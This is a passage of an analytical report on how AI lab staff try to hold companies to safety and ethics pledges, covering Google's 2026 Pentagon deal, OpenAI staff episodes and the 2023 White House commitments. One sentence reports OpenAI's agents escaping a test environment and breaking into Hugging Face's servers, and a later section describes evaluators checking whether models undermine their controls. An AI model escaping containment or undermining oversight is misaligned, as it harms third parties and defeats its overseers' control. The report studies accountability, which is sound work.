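Turner spent two months trying to keep Google from agreeing to an "all lawful use" deal. In late February, while other colleagues were joining OpenAI staff in a public letter, about 250 DeepMind and research employees signed Turner's petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind itself had all pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a body to review contracts. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, who never sent Turner an assessment.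 Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring Turner that the leadership would not sign such a deal, which gave anyone who believed them less reason to organise.

The 2018 revolt was still affecting Google's business eight years later. In March the *New York Times* reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven. The employees' signatures on the court brief added to the officials' worry that the company might back out again. That worry may not have helped the staff, because a supplier known for backing out has a reason to prove itself by accepting loose terms.

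On Monday 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They included over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but the organisers replied that nobody could enforce it. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

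The contract permits "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts interviewed for Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) said this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to comply. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use the government wants. Google also cannot see how people use its models on a network cut off from the internet.

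Google openly defended the contract. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in a memo to staff that the company had "proudly" worked with defence departments (Miller, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, 2026). Google said publicly that it was proud to join "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies that support national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). It added that it still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

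Google could argue that the contract would have satisfied the 2018 list, because it was selling access to a general model, Gemini, whose principal purpose is not to injure people. The argument is weaker for surveillance, because Google can't know whether a customer is respecting accepted norms if it can't observe how the customer uses the model.

The letter kept gathering names after the signing and had about a thousand by early May. Turner resigned, and knew of only one other person who had left over the contract by then, René Mayrhofer, a director in charge of Android security. Collins (2026) took the headline *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* from Mayrhofer's verdict. Dean had left by August, but no public evidence connects that departure with the Pentagon. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research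 engineer in London, resigned in October over Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries. The BBC found several more DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Google has kept the contract despite the resignations.

### How many people signed

Alphabet had 85,050 employees at the end of March 2018 and 103,459 a year later. It had about 183,000 at the end of 2024, and a 10% change since then would barely affect the percentages for 2026 below.

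| Protest | Signers | Workforce | Share | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter against Maven, 2018 | More than 4,000 | Alphabet, 85,050 | 4.7% | Let the contract end and published the list |
| DeepMind letter against military customers, 2024 | Nearly 200 | DeepMind only | About 5% | Kept the contracts |
| Letter against classified work, 27 April 2026 | About 600 | Alphabet, about 183,000 | 0.3% | Signed the contract that day |
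| The same letter, early May 2026 | About 1,000 | Alphabet, about 183,000 | 0.5% | Kept the contract |

The share of the workforce that signed in 2026 was about a ninth of the share in 2018, but that doesn't mean opposition fell by the same proportion. The figures count only people who heard about a letter, agreed with it, and dared to sign before the press reported the total. In 2018 staff knew about the contract they were campaigning against, and it had yet to be renewed. In 2026 management never told employees that it was negotiating, and a DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that some colleagues still hadn't heard of the letter a week after the signing. The totals also count a sales assistant and a chief scientist equally, although Google would find the chief scientist far harder to replace.

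The DeepMind signers of the 2024 letter made up as large a share of their lab as the Maven signers had of Alphabet, and they worked in a field where Google was competing hard for staff, yet they achieved nothing visible. A larger share of signers in 2026 might therefore not have been enough.

### Why the staff lost the second time

Many employees blame the job market. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers, and that companies hoped AI might replace some of them. That is plausible for most of the workforce, since people who fear losing their jobs are poorly placed to threaten to quit. In July 2026, 4,500 Google workers signed a petition for protection against layoffs (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026), more than four times as many as had signed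 against the Pentagon contract.

AI researchers are in a different position. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind is so worried about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years. Turner thought that even there, very few people had real power. Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, Turner reasoned, but it might give in to ten people it couldn't replace, or to Dean alone. Turner avoided building a large coalition of senior staff because Pichai could break one up with retention bonuses. If a few people accepted, the rest wouldn't know whether anyone else was still willing to leave.

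Dean supported Anthropic publicly but, as far as Turner could tell, never threatened to resign over Google's own contract. Turner inferred this from the contract's lack of binding limits, but the contract would also lack them if Dean had made a private threat that failed. If the inference is right, nobody tested the staff's strongest leverage. Belfield's forecast about scarce talent could then be correct and the pledge could still go unprotected, because the few people with real power have friends, shares and projects at the company and may prefer to stay.

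Organising has also become harder. Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google cracked down on internal communication, shutting many mailing lists and its internal social network. That can't explain the whole difference, because staff could still reach each other. Turner collected 250 signatures in a day or two, partly by noting who had reacted with a heart to a message in a DeepMind discussion channel. The organisers of the layoff petition reached thousands, though they had a union's help and a cause that affected every signer directly.

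Fear also played some part. The Next Web reported that a third of the people who signed the April letter asked for anonymity because they expected retaliation. Google had shown in 2024 that it would fire protesters in large numbers. But those firings followed sit-ins, which disrupt an office in a way that a letter doesn't, and nearly 200 DeepMind employees still signed a letter a month later.

Rivals' agreements had changed the situation more. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms before Google did, and on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google no longer stood out, and an engineer who wanted to leave on principle had fewer places to go. The public had already directed much of its anger at OpenAI's contract, even though Bullock thought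 Google's terms were looser. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan suspected the company was hoping people had "moved on".

Anthropic was the one large exception, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. Google had much to lose from similar treatment, since it sells widely to the government and was facing antitrust cases. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026) argues that the Maven protest worked because the contract was small and Google's business did not depend on it. In the cost model, G had been a few million dollars and K close to nothing. Both had grown by 2026, so a workforce as angry and as hard to replace as the one in 2018 might still have lost.

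This explanation has the best support, because it also fits the cases in between. Google gave up Maven and the drone contest, where the sums were modest and the connection to weapons was clear. It kept Nimbus despite opposition from a determined minority of its own AI researchers. The $10 billion bid fits less well, unless Google was already unlikely to win because of the missing certifications.

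There is less evidence that employees have come to approve of defence work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes a long effort to repair relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, including a 2024 essay by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar. But the people it quotes are executives and investors, and Reis had little evidence of a change among workers. News of the contract brought in several hundred more signatures within a week, so opinion had not turned completely. The views of the many thousands who never signed anything are unknown.

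### The union drive at DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's London staff concluded that they needed something more durable than letters. In May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at the lab voted 98 percent in favour of seeking recognition, as Nolan reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). Only union members voted, so the result doesn't show how much support there is among the roughly 1,000 people the union would represent. The organisers want Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. One researcher said that staff leverage had always meant making controversial projects so costly "that they are not worth it".

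Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks went badly, and on 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body that can order a ballot. A union official complained that managers had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites an article in WIRED. Steinhorn, writing on 1 December, expected a vote soon and put the number of staff concerned at 1,200.

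A recognised union would give the staff a standing organisation, so they would not have to organise again for each contract, but it might not give them a say over those contracts. Google has described the unions' request as one to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, and according to Steinhorn its legal position is that staff may not negotiate over which contracts the company takes. If that view prevails, the unions could win the ballot and still have no right to bargain over the pledge. They could try to strike over pay to put indirect pressure on Google, since Gemini needs constant maintenance, but Liguori, who had helped with the union effort before resigning, told Steinhorn that a strike was not close.

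The staff have made some progress toward speaking freely. Liguori published DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which bars them for life from sharing negative opinions about the lab. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, described growing frustration with such restrictions in the London office. According to Steinhorn, after the publicity the company began working on an amendment that would also cover existing contracts. If the amendment goes through, people who quit over a future military contract will be freer to tell the public why.

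## OpenAI's staff: when employees defend a pledge and when they do not

Google's staff wanted a pledge kept but could not make the company keep it. OpenAI's employees showed far more power in November 2023, when they forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman, but they have never used that power on the same scale for a safety promise. Their record shows whether powerful employees want a lab's pledges kept, and whether management can weaken the employees who do.

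| Episode | What staff wanted | What they could impose | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's removal, November 2023 | Altman back and the board gone | The loss of nearly the whole workforce | Altman returned within five days and most of the directors left |
| Computing power for a safety team, 2023–24 | The 20 percent OpenAI had promised | The loss of some leading safety researchers | OpenAI dissolved the team |
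| Exit agreements, May 2024 | Freedom to criticise OpenAI without risking their shares | Bad publicity, legal trouble and distrust among everyone who held shares | OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Government help to prepare a way of slowing AI development | Very little, and management already agreed | OpenAI endorsed the letter |
| Dismissal of three safety researchers, autumn 2026 | Lasting access for outside evaluators, and clear rules for working with them | Public criticism from the people dismissed | The dismissals stood, and a limited evaluator programme followed |

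### The revolt for Sam Altman

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that its primary duty was to humanity, and its non-profit board existed to hold it to that promise. Altman told an interviewer in June 2023 that it was important that "the board can fire me". The board fired him on Friday 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors and affirming its commitment to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone.

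By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned, and soon more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman a new lab and said it would hire any employees who wanted to follow him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier, also signed. By the following Wednesday Altman was back, and only one of the four directors who had removed him was still on the board.

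In the cost model, C was close to the value of the whole company. The signers also risked little by threatening to leave, because Microsoft promised to match their pay. Few employees who protest over a safety pledge will have a rich company offering to hire them all.

People still disagree about why so many signed, but the simplest explanation is money. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt, and Microsoft could match employees' salaries more easily than it could replace their shares.

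The signers gave a different reason. They wrote that the directors were incapable of overseeing the company, and that the board had told its managers that letting OpenAI be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". An employee who thought OpenAI was the best hope for safe AI could sincerely believe that the board was the greater danger to the mission, especially when the board would not explain itself. Toner, who lost her board seat over the affair, said on a podcast in May 2024 that staff had been led to see only two outcomes, Altman's return or the company's collapse. She also said that some feared retaliation if they opposed Altman.

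Nine-tenths of the workforce signed the petition, including people with each of these motives, so the signatures can't be used to separate them. An OpenAI paper on interpreting neural networks offers one small clue about the safety-minded staff. Nine of the people who wrote it still worked at OpenAI, and only five of them had signed when the total reached about 700, but nine people are too few to support a conclusion.

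The signers were not choosing to drop a safety promise, either. WilmerHale, a law firm hired to review the affair, concluded in March 2024 that the board removed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety. But the staff did defeat the one arrangement meant to hold OpenAI to its charter. Any later board would know that it could not remove a popular chief executive without the employees' consent, so the employees' leverage now protected Altman.

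### The promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

That wording made the pledge smaller than it sounded, and hard to check. The pledge covered a fixed quantity of chips, so if OpenAI's total supply doubled, the full share would be only 10 percent of the new total. Outsiders did not know how many chips the company had, or whether the team should receive its share at once or over four years. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* in May 2024 that the team had never received close to 20 percent, that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips, and that nobody had settled how to calculate the figure.

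Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. It also set up a Safety and Security Committee, which included many of the company's own directors and did not restore the promised chips. VentureBeat described the committee as an attempt to meet the concerns on OpenAI's own terms.

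More people left over the summer. Fortune (2024) reported that by August about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit earlier that year, said the departures weren't coordinated and were "just people sort of individually giving up".

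The employees who revolted in support of Altman had jointly threatened to quit unless the board met their demands, so the board could prevent the walkout by giving in. The safety researchers resigned one by one and made no demands, so management had nothing to concede. After they left, those who stayed also had less influence.

The Superalignment team's colleagues had less reason to help than they'd had in November. Other teams couldn't use the chips that went to Superalignment to build products or run experiments, so some of the gain from breaking this pledge went to other employees. Employees who are willing to defend their chief executive or their shares may have little interest in a promise that slows their own work.

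### Why the exit agreements fell so quickly

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike published those criticisms, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many made up most of their wealth. Kokotajlo had refused, and believed this meant giving up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

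Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He claimed not to have known about the provision and said he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that contained the terms and Altman's signature. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

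OpenAI backed down on its exit agreements within a week but never delivered the computing power it had pledged. Both stories broke in the same month, reached much the same readers and drew a lot of attention, so attention cannot explain the different outcomes.

The most important difference was probably that OpenAI could end the exit terms by sending a letter, whereas keeping the Superalignment promise meant diverting chips from its products for years. The evidence about the exit terms was also better, because anyone could read the agreements, while the dispute over computing power depended on anonymous sources and a number that nobody had defined. And the exit terms threatened every shareholder on the staff, including people who had just fought for Altman and had no particular interest in safety research. Recruits comparing offers would also have wondered what OpenAI shares were worth if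 the company might take them back.

OpenAI also faced some legal risk. American securities rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in July 2024 whistleblowers asked the commission to investigate OpenAI's agreements. The law may therefore explain part of what people credit to publicity.

OpenAI's withdrawal of these agreements made later enforcement easier, because former employees could now say publicly that the company had broken its word. They still could not disclose confidential information, which outsiders often need to tell whether a promise has been kept. The withdrawal is not itself an example of staff enforcing a pledge, because OpenAI had not broken one by using the agreements.

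Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic addressed that problem in June 2024 in a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", as The Hill quoted the letter. They asked labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff report concerns anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

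### "Pacing the Frontier"

OpenAI's employees next organised in large numbers in July 2026, with a letter. A week before it appeared, the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

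Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the short statement in full. The signers wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this was not guaranteed. They said leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Society might need to buy time, they added, but competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and the world lacked the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

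Some news outlets, including ABC7 Los Angeles in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described this as a demand to slow down. The signers had asked only for the means to slow down later, so people could sign without agreeing that AI companies should slow down now.

The letter opened on 28 July with 1,134 signatures. A copy of the list made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. OpenAI's signers included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. By October, OpenAI's total had risen to 394.

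| Lab | Signers by the evening of 28 July | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

OpenAI endorsed the letter that its employees signed, and Altman told reporters that the company had helped to shape its wording. He and Pachocki had already called in June for an international body that could coordinate a slowdown, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported. The letter is good evidence that hundreds of employees, many of them senior, were worried about the pace of development, but since they were not opposing their managers by signing, it is poor evidence that they would confront the company over it.

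The letter also gave them no promise to enforce, because OpenAI did not undertake to slow down. The signers accepted that competitive pressure would keep any lab from slowing down alone, and a manager could later give the same reason for abandoning a burdensome safety commitment. Mowshowitz thought the mild wording was justified because a stronger letter would have attracted fewer people. That is probably true, but the mild wording also makes the number of signatures weaker evidence of what the signers would risk.

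Almost a quarter of the first 1,134 signers (267) withheld their names, which also suggests caution. Some may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers rather than trouble at work. Even so, many people in the industry did not want to publicly sign a request that two of its leading companies supported.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Two months later OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had signed the letter and had coined the term "pacing", which the letter made popular.

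OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers between Monday 28 September and Thursday 1 October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI wrote in a statement on 9 October that it had parted ways with the three "last week", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The dismissals are often dated to 9 October, but that was when OpenAI defended its decision. The researchers had published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies the day before, on 8 October.

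OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details. It also denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required "a high degree of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

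The three gave separate explanations. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. He said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

Wang said OpenAI's stated reason concerned her access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company had given her that access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

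Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that people can catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's newest models to a news site, and said they had heard rumours about a shared board memo that nobody had raised with them.

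Nobody outside the company can settle which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't release without exposing more confidential material, and the three have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct well. OpenAI also needs to keep sensitive information confidential, and if it couldn't trust its staff to do that, it would have good reason to keep outside evaluators away from them.

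The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. Korbak described a meeting with the head of safety, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Colleagues who don't know what he did wrong can't tell how much contact with METR is safe, and the easiest response is to reduce it. Korbak and colleagues warned that everyone at the company would now be "guessing where the line is". Whatever OpenAI intended, unexplained dismissals can reduce both d and r in the cost model, because outsiders hear less and insiders become more afraid to object. The dismissals made it riskier for OpenAI's staff to talk to outsiders, whereas Google's limits on internal organising after Maven made it harder for its staff to find one another.

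Wang had urged colleagues to "take a stand now". Employees discussed the dismissals inside the company and on social media, but by late November they had made no joint threat to leave like the one they made for Altman in 2023.

### What became of the promise to evaluators

The three dismissed researchers were especially worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to retreat from a recent pledge. On 12 September, Altman had matched Anthropic's commitment to bring in independent evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The evaluators were to have desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings. Korbak and colleagues described the pledge as a promise of "ongoing, employee-like access".

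The dismissals can't explain all of the narrowing, because signs of a retreat had already appeared. On 22 September, at least six days before the dismissals, OpenAI said it was talking to METR and another group, Redwood Research, about assessing models during training. It confirmed no partner and set no terms, and said evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026).

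On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. One was METR, so the fear that OpenAI would stop working with it proved wrong. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

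Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which a team of six works inside OpenAI to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees who aren't on an approved list can't have substantive conversations with Apollo's team until OpenAI is involved.

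Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similarly limited terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves which staff come, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full report. Transluce wrote that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

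Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessor groups seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

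As of early December, OpenAI has not kept the promise in the form Altman made it. Outside evaluators are starting to work in its offices, which is more than most labs had allowed before 2026, but their access is temporary and much narrower than an employee's. OpenAI has not abandoned the promise either, as it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and broader access, although they have not settled the details. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything, but found that it fell short of Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI connected the programme to a White House accord and did not mention the September promise.

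The evaluators have done more to keep the shortfall visible than OpenAI's employees have. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo won the right to explain how the restrictions affected its conclusions. OpenAI needs respected evaluators if people are to believe the results, which gives these organisations some leverage. They could use it by withdrawing, but they would then lose the access they had gained.

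### A larger and different workforce

OpenAI had about 770 employees when they helped bring Altman back in 2023. By July 2026 LinkedIn listed 10,473, though its numbers are rough. Even if nobody had left, the 2023 employees would make up only about 7 percent of the later workforce. The 394 who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were less than 4 percent of the company in 2026, though the same number would have been half of it in 2023.

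Growth makes a mass walkout harder to organise, since nine-tenths of the staff is now more than 9,000 people. OpenAI's commercial ambitions were also already plain when newer employees joined, which may have attracted people less concerned about its original promises. But growth alone can't explain the low share of signers, because Anthropic had also grown to several thousand people and its employees signed at three times OpenAI's rate.

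Departures may explain part of that gap. Leike went to Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, ended up at Thinking Machines. Both signed the letter while working for their new employers. When worried researchers leave for a lab they trust more, they add to the staff who will hold that lab to its pledges and leave fewer such people at the old one. Employees still resign on principle, as Caitlin Kalinowski did over OpenAI's Pentagon contract in 2026, but single resignations have not forced the company to reverse a decision.

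### What whistleblower law protects

Legal protection could make it safer for the remaining employees to object. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes or regulatory violations, but the "Right to Warn" signers complained that many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees responsible for dealing with serious safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company. If an employee shows that their report contributed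 to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee who reports a breach of one can be protected even if no disaster is near. This helps only with pledges that a lab has written into its framework. It would have done little for the Superalignment team, whose complaint concerned a share of computing power that OpenAI had pledged in a blog post.

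It also covers only reports that employees make to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to newspapers or independent evaluators, so Korbak's conversations with METR would probably not qualify, but a warning from Balesni to a manager or director might. Nobody can tell whether any of the three would have a case without knowing what they reported and why OpenAI acted.

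Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed nationwide protection for people who report AI dangers to federal authorities or within their company. Such laws make objecting less risky for an individual, which should raise r among employees who already want a pledge kept, but they can't make other employees want it kept.

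## The 2023 White House commitments after a change of government

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven AI companies had made eight promises about how they would build and release their models. Biden left office eighteen months later, and Donald Trump repealed Biden's main executive order on AI. The promises remained on paper, so they offer some evidence of what happens to a pledge after the government that asked for it leaves office. That evidence is limited because many signatories had shown little sign of keeping the more demanding promises even while Biden was president.

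### What the companies promised

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies undertook to:

1. test major new models for dangerous abilities and social harms, using both staff and outside experts (a practice called red-teaming)
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and from dishonest insiders
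4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks
6. publish reports on what each major new model can do, where it fails and how people should use it
7. do research on social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders might never have released a model they applied to. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House changed the wording for these eight to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Apple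 became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

The administration presented the promises as a step toward binding rules. The July text called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a bridge to government action, with an executive order in preparation and legislation to follow. A company that signed could therefore expect bad conduct to bring stricter rules. Biden signed the order that October, requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but Congress never passed the legislation.

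Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their promises. The Associated Press story *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), carried by PBS, reported on the day of the announcement that the promises did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything about their models. In the cost model, d was low from the start because noticing a breach depended on journalists and researchers choosing to look for one.

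The companies also said they intended the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause contains no date or reference to a president. It also gives a company that finds the promises burdensome an odd incentive to support a mild law, since such a law could release it from them, while successful lobbying against regulation would prolong them.

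### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most thorough check. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on phrases from the White House text, with two to seven indicators per promise. For the fourth promise, they asked whether a company offered rewards for reporting weaknesses and whether its existing reward programme for software bugs covered AI systems.

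A company earned a point only if its own published material, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase described. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of the promises. Even people who had studied them closely could not always tell what would count as keeping them.

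| Joined | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13.3% |

These figures come from the detailed results in the paper's September 2025 version, where the mean for all 16 companies is 53.3 percent. The abstract in that October's conference proceedings gives 52 percent. For the protection of model weights, the average is 22.9 percent in the detailed results and 17 percent in the abstract. The detailed results give Palantir all three available points for this, and the abstract's figure leaves them out.

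Companies scored best on the commitments that required the least of them. All 16 published what their models could do, which companies selling a product have every reason to do anyway. The average score for watermarking was 92 percent, but many companies got those points automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images. Ten of the 16 scored zero on securing model weights, even with Palantir's points included. That security costs money and slows down a company's own researchers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared private information about risks with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. Much of the list was therefore shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

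The scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company with excellent security would score zero on model weights if its policy was not to discuss it, and that policy might be sensible. A company could also score well by publishing more than it practised. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported in 2024 that, according to a whistleblower in the *Washington Post*, OpenAI had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe. The company had rushed through its internal testing in a week.

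OpenAI also got full marks for rewarding people who report flaws. A few months before the cut-off, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the labs, had told Transformer that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have widened the programme by December, or the indicator may have been easy to satisfy. Stein-Perlman thought the original promise was so vague that a programme with many such exclusions "arguably complies".

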